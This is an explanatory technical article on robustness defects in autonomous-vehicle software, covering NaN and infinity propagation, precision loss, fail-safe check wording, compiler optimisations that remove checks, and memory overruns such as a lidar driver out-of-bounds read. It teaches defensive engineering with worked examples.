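# Common robustness defects in self-driving software: invalid numbers, memory overruns, old data and race conditions

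## What is a robustness defect in self-driving software?

A robustness defect is a flaw that makes software fail when its input is invalid or unusual, or when it runs under stressful conditions such as overload. Self-driving cars, mobile robots and drones depend on software that reads sensors many times a second, works out what is nearby and plans how to move. A robustness defect in that software can stay hidden through months of ordinary driving until an unusual condition triggers it. The program might receive a speed that is not a number, a laser scan with more points than it has memory for, or a position report that is two seconds old, or one part of the program might change a list of nearby cars while another part is reading it.

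Most driving software consists of *modules*, parts that run separately, each doing one job and passing on the result. According to *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (2026), this is the prevailing design, and a growing number of modules use AI. *LLMSec-AV* (Haque, Dasgupta and Rahman, 2026) points out that companies such as Waymo and Tesla keep their code private, so outside researchers who want to read source code work on open-source systems. The two largest are Autoware, which the company TIER IV started and the Autoware Foundation now maintains, and Apollo, from the Chinese company Baidu.

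### One cyclist, from laser scan to steering angle

Suppose a cyclist 30 metres ahead of an Autoware car drifts from the edge of the road into the car's lane. The car's lidar sensor measures distance with laser pulses. Each scan produces a list of 3D points called a *point cloud*, and some of those points lie on the cyclist.

*Perception* turns the points into objects. Autoware's *Perception component reference implementation design* describes a default setup in which a neural network named CenterPoint covers a square reaching 76.8 metres from the car in each direction, divided into a grid of 480 by 480 cells, each 0.32 metres wide. The network outputs a list of objects, each with a position, a shape, a class such as "bicycle" and a confidence score, and the software drops objects that score below 0.35. Alongside the network, a simpler program removes the ground points and groups the rest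 into clusters, which can catch an obstacle that the network misses.

Each detection comes from a single scan. *Tracking* links detections across scans, gives the cyclist an ID and estimates a velocity. In the simplest case, if the cyclist was 2.0 metres from the lane's centre in one scan and 1.9 metres a tenth of a second later, the sideways speed is 1 metre per second. Ten times a second, Autoware's tracker updates every object to its expected position at that moment and sends out the list of objects. *Prediction* then uses the lanes of a digital map to extend the cyclist's path over the next few seconds.

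*Planning* takes in the predicted paths, the map and the car's own position. According to *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026), planners conventionally find a path to the destination, then choose a behaviour (such as slowing down behind the cyclist or passing), then compute a trajectory that the car can physically drive. Planners have traditionally used rule-based code. Version 2.0 of Autoware adds AI planning alongside it, according to Autoware's *Architecture design*. Both approaches produce a series of waypoints, each with a position, a heading and a speed.

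*Control* makes the car follow the waypoints. Ishii (2026), in *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring*, sets out the arithmetic for one of Autoware's two steering methods. At each step, by default every 0.03 seconds, the controller picks a waypoint ahead and finds the circular arc that leads to it. If the arc has curvature k and the distance between the car's axles is L, the steering angle is

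δ = arctan(L × k).

For a car with L = 2.8 metres following an arc with a radius of 50 metres, k is 0.02 per metre and δ is about 3.2 degrees. A separate calculation sets the acceleration. The steering angle and the acceleration then pass through a command gate, which limits abnormal values such as a sudden change of steering, according to Autoware's *Control component design*. An adapter then converts the acceleration into pedal positions.

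As the car moves, its new position and speed feed back into perception and control. Because of this feedback, a bad number can stay in a filter that averages old and new values and corrupt every later result. *Robustness Testing of Autonomy Software* (Hutchison, Zizyte and colleagues, 2018) describes this pattern in real robots.

### Messages, callbacks and C++

A real system has many more parts than these five steps. *A Multi-Agent LLM Framework for Design Space Exploration in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) reports that a typical driving scenario in Autoware.Auto, a branch of the Autoware project, uses around 80 interconnected programs, and automated valet parking uses about 30. *Middleware*, a software layer beneath the modules, carries data between them. Autoware uses ROS 2, in which a module publishes messages on a named channel and every module subscribed to that channel receives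 them. Apollo has its own equivalent, Cyber RT.

A *message* is a packet of typed data. It usually starts with a timestamp and a sequence number, followed by the content. A message about the car's own motion, for example, contains decimal numbers for position, orientation and speed. The type guarantees only the form of the data. Haque and colleagues note that a field for a 64-bit decimal number can validly contain infinity or *NaN* ("not a number"), the value that marks an undefined result such as zero divided by zero.

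When a message arrives or a timer fires, the middleware runs a *callback*, a function that the module's programmer wrote for that event. According to ROS 2's *Executors*, the component that runs callbacks can use one thread or several. A single thread runs callbacks one at a time, but with several threads, the callback that stores the car's new position may run at the same time as the one that reads it to compute a steering angle, unless the programmer has put both in a group that prevents this. Modules may also share an operating-system process. Ishii describes how Autoware does this with several control modules to save communication time, but a memory fault in one of them can then crash the rest.

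Both systems are written mainly in C++. *Unveiling Security Weaknesses in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that it makes up 92.1% of Autoware's main code collection and 74.5% of Apollo. C++ programs run fast and control memory directly, which suits a machine that must process a full laser scan in a fraction of a second. But the language leaves much of the checking to the programmer. Ordinary array access does not check whether the index is inside the array, nothing stops two threads from changing the same memory at once, and on ordinary processors a floating-point division of zero by zero produces NaN and the program keeps running.

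### What "robust" means, and what it leaves out

The IEEE, the professional body for electrical and electronics engineers, defined robustness in its 1990 glossary of software terms as the degree to which software "can function correctly in the presence of invalid inputs or stressful environmental conditions". Shahrokni and Feldt (2013) adopted this definition in their review of research on software robustness. According to SEBoK's *Robustness (glossary)*, a 2010 international standard uses the same wording.

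"Function correctly" needs some interpretation when the input is invalid, because no steering angle is right if a cyclist's distance is given as NaN. In practice, a robust module rejects the value, reports the problem and switches to a safe fallback. Invalid input is not always easy to recognise, because some values are wrong only in combination. Hutchison and colleagues mention a configuration that set both the sine and the cosine of an angle to zero, which is impossible for any angle, and messages in which the stated size of a two-dimensional array disagrees with its height and width.

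Developers sometimes dismiss a defect because they believe the input that triggers it will never occur. The same team reported a flaw that let a robot arm receive an unbounded negative angle and strike its own base. The developers considered such input implausible. A few weeks later, they accidentally triggered the flaw on the real robot and seriously damaged an expensive tool at the end of the arm. They then fixed the flaw.

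A robustness defect is different from a wrong prediction by a learned model. Koopman's *Software Risk and Autonomy* (2018) shows a perception system that misses a person standing next to a light pole. The image was valid and the code may have been correct, but the trained network gave the wrong output. Engineers expect some errors of this kind, and Autoware's *Perception component design* lists "100% accuracy" among its non-goals. Fixing such errors takes better training data or a better model, whereas fixing a missing check for NaN takes a few lines of code. The distinction is sometimes unclear. Fog is a stressful environmental condition, and machine-learning researchers also use "robustness" for a network's tolerance of fog and blur. Koopman separates the two kinds of problem by listing his advice on NaN, clocks and configuration files under "non-machine learning" lessons.

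A deliberate attack is also different from a defect, but an attacker can take advantage of one. Unless the operator sets up ROS 2's optional security features, anyone with access to the vehicle's internal network can publish messages on its channels. Software that doesn't check for NaNs will accept one whether an intruder sent it or a faulty sensor driver produced it by accident. Haque and colleagues therefore treat many ordinary defects as weaknesses that an attacker might exploit by forging, delaying or suppressing messages. They leave out attacks that fool the sensors physically, for instance with false laser echoes, which can produce well-formed data.

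### The four families

*Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation* (Koopman and Wagner, 2016) describes four groups of defects that engineers repeatedly found when they fed bad values to autonomous machines. The examples came from ASTAA, a stress-testing project at Carnegie Mellon University's National Robotics Engineering Center. The last column of the table below applies each group to the cyclist.

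| Family | Faults on the 2016 list | A possible effect |
|---|---|---|
| Floating-point handling | Infinity, NaN, limited precision | The cyclist's speed becomes NaN, and every later comparison with it misleads the planner |
| Array indexing and allocation | Arrays that are too small, buffer overflows (writing past the end of reserved memory), arrays so large that they exhaust memory | A dense scan overruns the detector's array and the program crashes |
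| Time | Clocks that jump or run backwards, failure to reject stale data | The car steers around the place where the cyclist used to be |
| Dynamic state | Race conditions that wrongly add or remove items in lists of objects or planned movements; faults in the automatic recovery of unused memory | The tracker deletes the cyclist while the planner is reading the list |

In a *race condition*, the result depends on the order in which concurrent operations happen to run. The families of defects overlap, because a race can cause a memory error. For example, if the tracker shortens a list while the planner is stepping through it, the planner may read past the new end.

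The list gives examples without counts, and it favours flaws that bad data can trigger, because the method behind it injects bad data. Later work based on different evidence still supports it. Haque and colleagues built their 2026 catalogue of 18 weakness classes from public vulnerability records, security research and the documented behaviour of ROS 2. The catalogue includes at least one class for each of the four families: a missing check for NaN or infinity, a message field that the program uses as an array index without validation, a missing check for stale input, and a race on shared safety-critical data.

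### Crash, hang and silent failure

The same defect can cause different kinds of failure. In a *crash*, the process ends with an error code or a dump of its memory. In a *hang*, the process still exists but stops communicating or responding. In a *silent failure*, the module delivers a wrong output without crashing, hanging or reporting an error.

One of the robots that Hutchison and colleagues tested compared its current speed with a limit. When the speed reading was NaN (not a number), the check for excess speed returned false, as ordering comparisons with NaN always do, so the robot sped up indefinitely. If the program had crashed on the bad reading, the robot might have stopped. The team argues that a vehicle that breaks its speed limit among people can do far more harm than one that aborts and stands still.

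That argument needs a qualification for cars, because a car keeps moving if its software crashes at motorway speed. Koopman and Wagner propose a simple backup system that only has to work for the few seconds the car needs to stop in its lane or reach the roadside. Something must trigger the backup, however. The operating system or middleware can detect a software crash at once, but a silent failure leaves no trace for them to detect.

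A crash in one module can become a silent failure in the next. If the perception module crashes when a cyclist is 12 metres away, the planner may keep using the last message, which still puts the cyclist at 12 metres. Haque and colleagues note that unless a receiver checks timestamps or whether the sender is still running, it cannot distinguish unchanged data from a failed sender.

Testers who watch only for crashes and hangs will therefore miss some of the worst defects. They also need to check *safety invariants*, conditions that must always hold whatever the input, such as "the vehicle does not move while the emergency stop is on." Some invariants concern a single quantity, such as a maximum speed or a deadline. Others relate several quantities over time, such as the rule that fans must never be off for more than 10 seconds while the motors are on. A monitor can check many such rules by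 reading the messages between modules, without changing the modules.

In the bug reports that Hutchison and colleagues analysed, about 69% of the findings came from checks for crashes and hangs. That share partly reflects what the testers could check for, because some systems had no written safety requirements. On one system that had them, 64% of the bugs broke a safety requirement without causing a crash or a hang. A single system is weak evidence for the exact proportion, but it shows that testers who check only for crashes and hangs can miss many bugs.

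The wording of an invariant also matters. Another vehicle in the same project ignored its speed limit only in reverse, because its code compared the signed speed with the limit. With a limit of 5 metres per second, a car reversing at 8 has a speed of −8, which is below 5. A monitor that raises an alarm when "speed is greater than the limit" would miss this case, and it would also miss a speed of NaN. It is safer to require that the absolute speed be at most the limit and to count every other result as a violation.

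## How do NaN, infinity and lost precision get past safety checks?

A speed check that is correct for every real number can still let a vehicle accelerate without limit, because the speed variable can hold a value that isn't a real number. Nearly all processors follow IEEE 754, a standard that defines how computers store numbers with a fractional part and what each operation on them returns. Its rules are predictable, but some differ from ordinary arithmetic, and safety checks tend to fail where they differ.

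An ordinary IEEE 754 number has the form ±1.f × 2^e, which is scientific notation in base two. *Double precision* uses 64 bits: one for the sign, 11 for the exponent e and 52 for the fraction f. *Single precision* uses 32 bits, divided into 1, 8 and 23. The standard reserves the highest exponent for infinity, which has a fraction of zero, and NaN, which has any other fraction.

Most of the results in this table come from GNU's manual for the C language and from *Infinity and NaN*, part of GNU's manual for a widely used C library.

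| Operation | Result |
|---|---|
| 1 / 0 | ∞ |
| log(0) | −∞ |
| A result too large for the format | ∞ or −∞ |
| 0 / 0, ∞ − ∞, 0 × ∞, √(−1) | NaN |
| 4 / ∞ | 0 |
| arctan(∞) | π/2 |
| NaN + 1, NaN × 0 | NaN |
| NaN < 5, NaN > 5, NaN = NaN | false |

None of these operations stops the program by default. According to GNU, the processor only sets a flag or returns a special value. A programmer can add code that reads the flags, or request a signal that, according to GNU, ends the program unless the programmer arranges otherwise. Software that does neither continues with the result.

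Ordering comparisons with NaN cause most of the trouble because they return false. NaN has no position on the number line, so it can't be greater or less than another number, but the comparison must still return true or false. man.bsd.lv's *ieee* lists the default result of an invalid operation as "NaN, or FALSE", meaning NaN if the operation produces a number and false if it produces a truth value. So "NaN > 5" and "NaN ≤ 5" are both false. For real numbers, exactly one of the two must be true, and programmers rely on that when they write "if" and "else".

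NaN also spreads, because addition, subtraction, multiplication and division all return NaN if either input is NaN. If the cyclist's position is NaN, the velocity that the tracker computes from it is also NaN, and so is the path that the prediction module computes from that velocity. A neural network can spread NaN in the same way, because it consists largely of multiplications and additions.

Infinity behaves differently because a later calculation can turn it into a finite number. In the steering formula δ = arctan(L × k), a faulty calculation that makes the curvature k infinite gives a steering angle δ of 90 degrees. No ordinary car can turn its front wheels that far, but a later test for infinity would not detect the error because 90 is finite.

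### Sensors send these values on purpose

It would be simpler if NaN and infinity appeared only after a mistake. In ROS they are also ordinary sensor output. Open Robotics' *Informational Distance Measurements*, a convention known as REP 117, assigns a meaning to each of them in range readings:

- −∞ means that the sensor detected something too close to measure.
- NaN means that the measurement is erroneous.
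- +∞ means that nothing came back, so there is probably no object within range.

Before the convention, sensor drivers reported the maximum range when nothing came back, and often "maximum range + 1" for an invalid reading. A reading of exactly the maximum could therefore come from a real wall or from empty air.

REP 118, *Depth Images* (Mihelich, 2011), applies the same three values to depth cameras, where each pixel holds a distance in metres as a single-precision number. Drivers may instead send whole millimetres as 16-bit integers. Integers have no NaN, so Open Robotics uses 0 for an invalid depth in that format, and a program that takes the 0 literally will place an obstacle against the lens.

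Not all drivers follow REP 117 exactly. According to a support reply in *There is still nan when i use neural mode in ros*, on the forum of the camera maker Stereolabs, the company's depth maps contain NaN both where confidence is low and where an object is too close. REP 117 calls for −∞ in the second case. The reply suggests a setting that fills the gaps, but warns that the added depths may contain errors.

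Correct readings can also produce NaN in the next calculation. A program might estimate an object's speed by subtracting two successive ranges and dividing by the tenth of a second between them. If both ranges are +∞, the subtraction gives ∞ − ∞, which is NaN. A NaN reading can also hide the closest obstacle. A program might look for that obstacle by storing the first range in a scan and replacing it whenever it finds a smaller one. If the first range is NaN, no later range counts as smaller, so the result stays NaN even if there is an obstacle 5 metres away.

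REP 117 warns about exactly one trap, and it is the one that matters most here. Programmers commonly write a range check in two ways:

```
A:  if (min < range && range < max)   accept
    else                              reject

B:  if (range < min || range > max)   reject
    else                              accept
```

The two versions agree for every real number except readings exactly on a limit, and both reject the infinities. With NaN, every comparison is false, so both versions take the "else" branch, which rejects the reading in version A and accepts it in version B.

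### Two checks, line by line

The robot that sped up indefinitely had a check of type B. Hutchison and colleagues describe it in words. In code, it amounts to something like this:

```
1  if (speed > limit)
2      slow_down()
3  else
4      follow_throttle_command()
```

Suppose the limit is 5 metres per second. At a speed of 4, the comparison in line 1 is false, so line 4 runs and the robot follows the throttle. At 6, the comparison is true and the robot slows down. When the speed reading is NaN, the comparison is false, so line 4 runs and the robot gains speed. The reading is still NaN in the next cycle, so line 4 runs again, however fast the robot is really going.

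A steering limiter makes two comparisons, one for each side, and NaN passes both. Haque and colleagues wrote a short example of this weakness class, "missing NaN or infinity validation". The example shows a pattern to look for, not a confirmed bug in Autoware. The code computes how far the car is from its target, multiplies by a gain, trims the result to the permitted range and sends it to the steering. The table shows four inputs at each step, with a gain of 0.5 and a limit of 0.6 radians (about 34 degrees).

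| Step | Error 0.4 | Error 3 | Error ∞ | Error NaN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| steer = 0.5 × error | 0.2 | 1.5 | ∞ | NaN |
| if steer > 0.6, set it to 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | NaN |
| if steer < −0.6, set it to −0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | NaN |
| Steering command sent | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | NaN |

The limiter does catch infinity, but it converts this meaningless input into a full turn of the wheel, which every downstream module receives as a valid number.

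In *MPC controller produces nan results sometimes*, a developer of Autoware.Auto reported that a controller had sent NaN as both the acceleration and the front-wheel angle while following some recorded trajectories. The rear-wheel angle in the same message was a normal 0.0. The developer asked for a controller that always sends valid output, even when it can't compute a valid command.

### What the machine does with the NaN

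In October 2020, a driverless race car set off from the grid at the Thruxton circuit and steered into a concrete wall. Stumpf (2020), in *Here's Why That Autonomous Race Car Crashed Straight Into a Wall*, reconstructed the cause from a team engineer's Reddit comments. During a preparatory lap with a human driving, something turned the steering signal into NaN. The signal was still NaN when the car switched to driving itself. The acceleration command was normal, but the steering locked fully to the right.

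The NaN appeared in the operators' telemetry among about 1,500 other values, but they were watching the summary indicators. Those were all green because the team had written checks only for failures it had thought of, and a NaN in that value was not one of them. The account comes from one engineer, but it is unusually specific and is the clearest case on record of a NaN causing a full-size vehicle to steer into an obstacle.

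The car steered full right because it read the NaN as a normal but very large number, according to Car Throttle's *Roborace Autonomous Car Crashes Into Wall Immediately After Setting Off*. Converting a floating-point NaN to an integer can have this effect. C++ leaves the result undefined, so it depends on the processor. Intel-type processors typically return the most negative integer available, while ARM processors return 0. The same defect could therefore steer one vehicle into a wall and leave another driving straight on. If a program uses the most negative integer as a position in an array, it may also read far outside the array.

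A 2026 bug in PX4, an open-source drone autopilot, shows that the effect of a NaN can depend on the processor. PX4's command messages use NaN deliberately. PX4's *Offboard Mode* explains that a message counts as a position command only if its position field is not NaN. One user wanted to control a drone by acceleration alone and therefore set the vertical velocity to NaN. This worked in simulation on a laptop, but on the drone a limiter changed the NaN into the maximum downward velocity, as jmltt reported in *Platform-Specific PX4 Bug*. The user described in an earlier post, *ROS2 Offboard*, how every acceleration command then had to overcome a constant command to descend.

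An engineer at ModalAI, which makes the drone's computer, reproduced the fault and traced it with the AI coding tool Codex. PX4's limiter has the same structure as the steering example, and by the rules of C++ it should return NaN unchanged. But the compiler had replaced the check against the upper limit with a "minimum" instruction. On that chip, the minimum of NaN and 1 is 1, so the limiter turned NaN into 1, the upper limit. The engineer added an explicit test for NaN in July 2026.

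Chips handle NaN differently in minimum and maximum operations partly because the IEEE 754 standard allows it. According to Microchip's *Minimum and Maximum Functions*, the 2019 edition defines two versions of each operation. If one input is NaN, the first version returns the other number and the second returns NaN. In plain C++, the order of the arguments also matters: `std::max(NaN, 3.0)` returns NaN and `std::max(3.0, NaN)` returns 3. Testing a limiter only on desktop computers therefore doesn't show how it will handle NaN in the vehicle.

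### Writing the check so that it fails safe

Hutchison and colleagues recommend putting the error handling on the branch that runs when the comparison is false. For the speeding robot, that means testing for permission to continue:

```
if (abs(speed) <= limit)
    follow_throttle_command()
else
    slow_down_and_report()
```

A NaN speed now leads to the "else" branch, as does a NaN limit, which a damaged configuration file might cause. The absolute value makes the check cover reversing too. The repair is fragile, however, because the two forms look equivalent, and a colleague tidying the code may swap the branches and write "speed > limit" again. A comment and a test with a NaN input help prevent this.

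Trimming an infinite steering value to the limit hides the problem. Before trimming, the steering limiter should call `std::isfinite(steer)`, which returns false for infinity and NaN, and block the command if the check fails.

After a check rejects a value, the right response depends on what the value measures. A single NaN in a laser scan is routine, and the software should just drop that point, because a car that braked hard for every one would endanger the traffic behind it. A NaN in the car's own speed is more serious, because there may be no second reading to use instead. Programmers often handle such values in an input guard, where data enters a module, so that the functions inside receive only finite numbers. But the guard can't catch a NaN that the module itself produces.

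### One bad reading in a filter

Sensor readings are noisy, so tracking and localisation modules blend each new reading with their previous estimate. In the simplest version,

new estimate = old estimate + K × (reading − old estimate),

where K is a weight between 0 and 1. Suppose K is 0.2 and the estimated distance to the cyclist is 30.0 metres. A reading of 29.5 changes the estimate to 29.9. If the next reading is NaN, the estimate becomes NaN. The reading after that is a good one, 29.3, and the filter computes NaN + 0.2 × (29.3 − NaN), which is NaN. Every later estimate contains the previous one, so no number of good readings will repair it.

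An average over the last ten readings recovers from a NaN after ten steps if the program adds up all ten readings each time. Many programs save work by keeping a running total, adding the newest reading and subtracting the oldest. Once a NaN enters that total, the total stays NaN permanently, because subtracting the NaN when it becomes the oldest reading computes NaN − NaN, which is also NaN.

A *Kalman filter* works like the formula above but recalculates K at every step from the covariance, a matrix that describes how uncertain the estimate is. Many such filters reject readings that lie too far from the prediction. A test written as "reject if distance > threshold" lets NaN through, as in version B of the range check. Robots commonly use an *extended* Kalman filter, which recomputes the covariance with slopes taken at the current estimate, so a NaN estimate can make the covariance NaN too.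 A reset must then replace both.

The filter can also produce a NaN even when all its inputs are good. According to *EKF and UKF NaN divergence in ROS 2 sensor fusion*, rounding errors can build up in the covariance until it no longer describes a possible uncertainty, roughly as if a variance had become negative. Some filters take a square root of the covariance, and the square root of a negative number is NaN. The guide describes a filter that runs normally for seconds or minutes, then outputs only NaN until it is restarted. A display may show the robot at the origin of the map.

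Individual support requests show that the fault persists in practice, as the arithmetic predicts, although they provide little evidence of how often it occurs. In *robot_localization Ouputs NaNs when IMU/Odom messages not NaNing, works in RobotPoseEKF* (2017), a user switched filter packages after running the older one for more than a year without trouble. The new filter's output filled with NaNs after an unpredictable time, although the incoming messages looked ordinary. A log from February 2026 in *SDK 5.2 pose integration with robot localization* shows a filter that does check its own output. The check detects the NaN and reports a critical error but doesn't reset the filter, so the error repeats every cycle, about every 33 milliseconds.

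### Compiler options that remove the check

A compiler can remove correctly written checks for NaN and infinity when it optimises a program. Normally, it can't simplify x − x to 0, because the result is NaN if x is NaN or infinite. The option `-ffinite-math-only` allows this simplification. GCC's *Options That Control Optimization* says the option lets the compiler assume that no argument or result is NaN or infinite. The better-known options `-ffast-math` and `-Ofast` include it, but the ordinary optimisation levels do not.

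*Optimizations enabled by -ffast-math* (2021) shows that, with the option on, the compiler may replace x − x and x × 0 with 0. A NaN that would have spread visibly through the program can then become a plausible zero. GCC also replaces `isnan(x)`, the standard test for NaN, with "false", so a line meant to halt the program when x is NaN does nothing. The fail-safe speed check may also miss a NaN, because a compiler allowed to ignore NaN can rewrite "not (speed ≤ limit)" as "speed > limit".

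Compiler developers disagreed about whether this is reasonable. In the discussion *Should isnan be optimized out in fast-math mode?*, Chris Tetreault argued that a programmer who chooses the option has declared that the code contains no NaNs, so checking for them makes little sense. Deleting the check can also remove a whole branch from a loop that runs often. Opponents replied that the option should cover the results of arithmetic, not values that arrive from elsewhere. One gave the example of a real-time program that processes a huge array in which NaN marks the elements to skip. The calculations never produce a NaN and run much faster with the option, but the program still needs a working NaN test to find the marked elements. A perception module reading a depth image under REP 118 is in a very similar situation.

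One participant suggested that developers who want their checks to work should turn on fast maths only in the release build. In a vehicle, this would make the checks unreliable in the software that runs on the road. It is safer to compile the checking code without fast maths, or to examine the stored bits as an integer, which the option does not affect.

Compiler warnings help somewhat. In January 2024, Clang gained a warning for code that uses NaN or infinity while these options are on. Soon afterwards, zeroomega (2024) reported in *Add warning when INF or NAN are used in a binary operation* that the warning also stopped the build of audio software that had turned on fast maths and then restored infinities and NaNs with further options. False alarms like this tempt developers to switch warnings off.

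### When the number is finite but too coarse

Lost precision is harder to detect than NaN or infinity, which have their own tests, because it produces ordinary numbers that are slightly or badly wrong. Single precision keeps 24 significant binary digits, counting the leading 1, so the gap between neighbouring values grows with their size. For a number between 2^e and 2^(e+1), the gap is 2^(e−23) in single precision and 2^(e−52) in double precision.

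| Stored quantity | Example | Gap, single precision | Gap, double precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance at the edge of the detection grid | 76.8 m | 0.008 mm | far below 0.001 mm |
| Seconds since start, after one day | 86,400 s | 7.8 ms | far below 0.001 ms |
| Distance from the equator, central Japan | 3,950,000 m | 25 cm | below 0.001 mm |
| A corrupted angle | 200,000,000 rad | 16 rad | 0.00000003 rad |
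| Unix time, February 2026 | 1,771,446,083 s | 128 s | 0.0000002 s |

The corrupted angle can hang a program. Software often needs to bring an angle into the range from −π to π, and an obvious way is to subtract full turns:

```
while (angle > pi)
    angle = angle - 2 * pi
```

For an angle of 7 radians, the loop subtracts 2π (about 6.28) once and leaves about 0.72. If the angle is 200,000,000 in single precision, the same subtraction should give 199,999,993.72. The nearest values that the format can hold are 199,999,984 and 200,000,000, and the second is closer, so the computer rounds back to the number it started with. The condition is still true, and the loop never ends. Hutchison and colleagues found that a sufficiently large angle caused a hang of this kind in one of the systems they tested.

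With slightly smaller values, the loop ends but gives a wrong angle. Around 100,000,000, the gap between representable numbers is 8, so each pass removes 8 radians instead of 6.28, and the loop takes more than ten million passes. An infinite angle hangs the loop in any precision, because ∞ − 2π is still ∞. If the angle is NaN, the first comparison is false, so the loop never runs and the result is NaN.

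No steering wheel turns through 200 million radians, so the value must come from a fault such as uninitialised memory or a wrong unit. A library function such as `std::remainder` wraps the angle in one call and avoids the hang, but it can't recover the true heading. Neighbouring floats at this size are 16 radians apart, which is more than two and a half full turns, so the program should reject the angle.

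Map coordinates cause the same problem with normal values. Suppose the software stores the cyclist's distance from the equator in single precision, which at that distance can only represent values 25 centimetres apart. In three successive scans, the true position ends in 2.0, 1.9 and 1.8 metres, but the stored values end in 2.0, 2.0 and 1.75. The cyclist is moving at a steady 1 metre per second, but the program computes a speed of 0 and then 2.5. Subtracting two large, nearly equal numbers removes the digits they share and leaves mostly rounding error, which *Floating Point in Depth* (Stallman, 2022) covers under the heading "significance loss". Software can avoid this by measuring positions from a nearby point or by using double precision.

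Stored times lose even more precision. Unix time counts the seconds since the start of 1970. The first error in the February 2026 filter log has the time 1,771,446,083.41. Single precision can store 1,771,446,016 or 1,771,446,144 but nothing in between, so the computer stores the later one, which is about a minute in the future. Messages 33 milliseconds apart get the same time. A check that rejects data older than half a second would compute an age of 0 for as long as two minutes, then an age of 128 seconds for a message that had just arrived. ROS 2 avoids this by sending times as two integers, one for seconds and one for nanoseconds, but the problem returns if a programmer converts them to a single-precision number to make subtraction easier.

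### Dividing by almost nothing

Planners often estimate *time to collision*, the gap to the vehicle ahead divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. A gap of 20 metres closing at 5 metres per second gives a time to collision of 4 seconds. A car might brake when this value is below 2 seconds. The formula is unreliable when the closing speed is near zero, as it is most of the time in ordinary traffic.

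| Situation | Gap | Closing speed | Time to collision | Brakes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approaching | 20 m | 5 m/s | 4 s | No |
| Equal speeds | 20 m | 0 m/s | ∞ | No |
| Equal speeds, opposite sign convention | 20 m | −0 m/s | −∞ | Yes, wrongly |
| Slowly falling behind | 20 m | −0.01 m/s | −2,000 s | Yes, wrongly |
| Bumpers touching, both stationary | 0 m | 0 m/s | NaN | No, wrongly |

The third row follows from the standard, which has a positive and a negative zero. If two speeds x and y are equal, 1/(x − y) is ∞ but −1/(y − x) is −∞ (man.bsd.lv), although the two expressions are algebraically the same. If a programmer subtracts the car's own speed from the other car's and then flips the sign, equal speeds give negative zero, and the car brakes for no reason. Measurement noise has a similar effect, because a closing speed that flickers between 0.01 and −0.01 makes the result jump between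 2,000 and −2,000 seconds.

Haque and colleagues give division by zero its own class in their catalogue, for cases where outside data can influence the divisor. Adding a tiny constant to the divisor, a common repair, prevents an exact zero in the second and third rows but leaves the fourth wrong. It is better to avoid the division. The car may continue if

gap > 2 × closing speed + 1,

where the gap is in metres and the final 1 is a minimum distance, and must brake otherwise. In the first four rows the car continues, as it should. In the last row, 0 is not greater than 1, so the car holds its brakes. If either measurement is NaN, the comparison is false and the car brakes as well.

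## How do sensor data and object lists overrun the memory set aside for them?

Much of the data in driving software comes in lists whose length changes from one message to the next. A point cloud contains roughly one point for each laser pulse that returns, so a scan between buildings has more points than one in an open field. The list of tracked objects may be empty on a country road and have more than a hundred entries at a busy crossing. A trajectory with a waypoint every 0.1 seconds needs 50 waypoints to cover 5 seconds and 80 to cover 8 seconds.

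The program must reserve memory for each list. It can request the right amount when a message arrives, or reserve a fixed amount in advance, which makes timing more predictable but limits how much data fits. Many neural networks require a fixed amount because their input has a fixed shape. Both approaches fail if the code uses a length or a position without checking it against the memory actually reserved.

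### What C++ does with a bad index

An array occupies one continuous stretch of memory. To find element number i, the program computes

address = start + i × element size.

The formula gives an address for any i. Suppose an array holds 100 distances of 8 bytes each, numbered 0 to 99. Then i = 100 gives the address just after the array, and i = −1 gives the address 8 bytes before its start. Ordinary C++ indexing, `distances[i]`, doesn't compare i with the array's length, but `distances.at(i)` does. If i is out of range, `at` raises an error that ends the program unless other code handles it.

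C++ leaves the result of an out-of-range access undefined. If the address lies outside the program's memory, the operating system normally ends the program. But systems usually protect memory in blocks of 4,096 bytes or more, so a small overrun often reads or overwrites other data in the program's memory.

A write past the end of the reserved memory changes whatever is stored there. Suppose a speed limit of 5 metres per second is stored directly after the 100 distances. If another object appears 30 metres away, the program overwrites the limit with 30, and a correctly written speed check then allows 30 metres per second. A read past the end returns the neighbouring bytes, which the program treats as data. Using memory that another thread has already released can have the same effects.

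### A lidar packet that ends too soon

Nebula, TIER IV's package of lidar drivers, had a defect in its drivers for Velodyne sensors that made data from neighbouring memory appear as obstacles. These sensors send their readings in packets of 1,206 bytes, containing 12 blocks of 100 bytes followed by 6 bytes of other information. Each block contains a direction and 32 distance readings. According to ROS Index's *Package Summary* (2026), the decoders read fixed positions in the packet without checking how many bytes had arrived, so they read past the end of any packet that was too short.

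If only 100 bytes arrive, the first block is real and the other 11 come from whatever the program had stored next to the packet. This could produce up to 352 false readings. On the 32-laser model, each distance is a 16-bit number in steps of 4 millimetres, so any two bytes decode to a distance between 0 and 262 metres, and most of those distances look plausible.

VulnCheck's advisory *TIER IV Nebula 1.2.0 Heap Out-of-Bounds Read* describes how the driver silently published such points to Autoware. They could make the car brake for an obstacle that isn't there, while the cyclist's real points might be among those that never arrived. VulnCheck rates the possible harm to the data as high and to availability as none. An attacker needed only to send a short packet to the sensor's network port, because this driver, unlike others, did not restrict the sender's address.

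According to ROS's *Class Vlp32Decoder*, the old decoding function received the packet in a container that records its own length, so a check would have taken one line. But the function returned nothing, which left it no direct way to report a bad packet. In outline, the fix changed both:

```
before:  void unpack(packet, time)
             read blocks at bytes 0, 100, 200 ... 1100

after:   PacketDecodeStatus unpack(packet, time)
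             if (packet.size() != 1206)
                 return an error status
             read blocks at bytes 0, 100, 200 ... 1100
```

The driver now drops such a packet, losing less than 1% of a scan, and logs an error. *CVE-2026-74238* (2026), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, dates the public report to 17 August. The release with the fix followed on 11 November.

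### Dimensions that disagree with the data

Image and map messages usually contain a width, a height and an array of values, and the message type doesn't force the three to agree. Suppose a depth image has a stated size of 640 by 480 pixels, or 307,200 in total, but its array contains only 256,000. A loop over every row and column will read 51,200 pixels past the end of the array.

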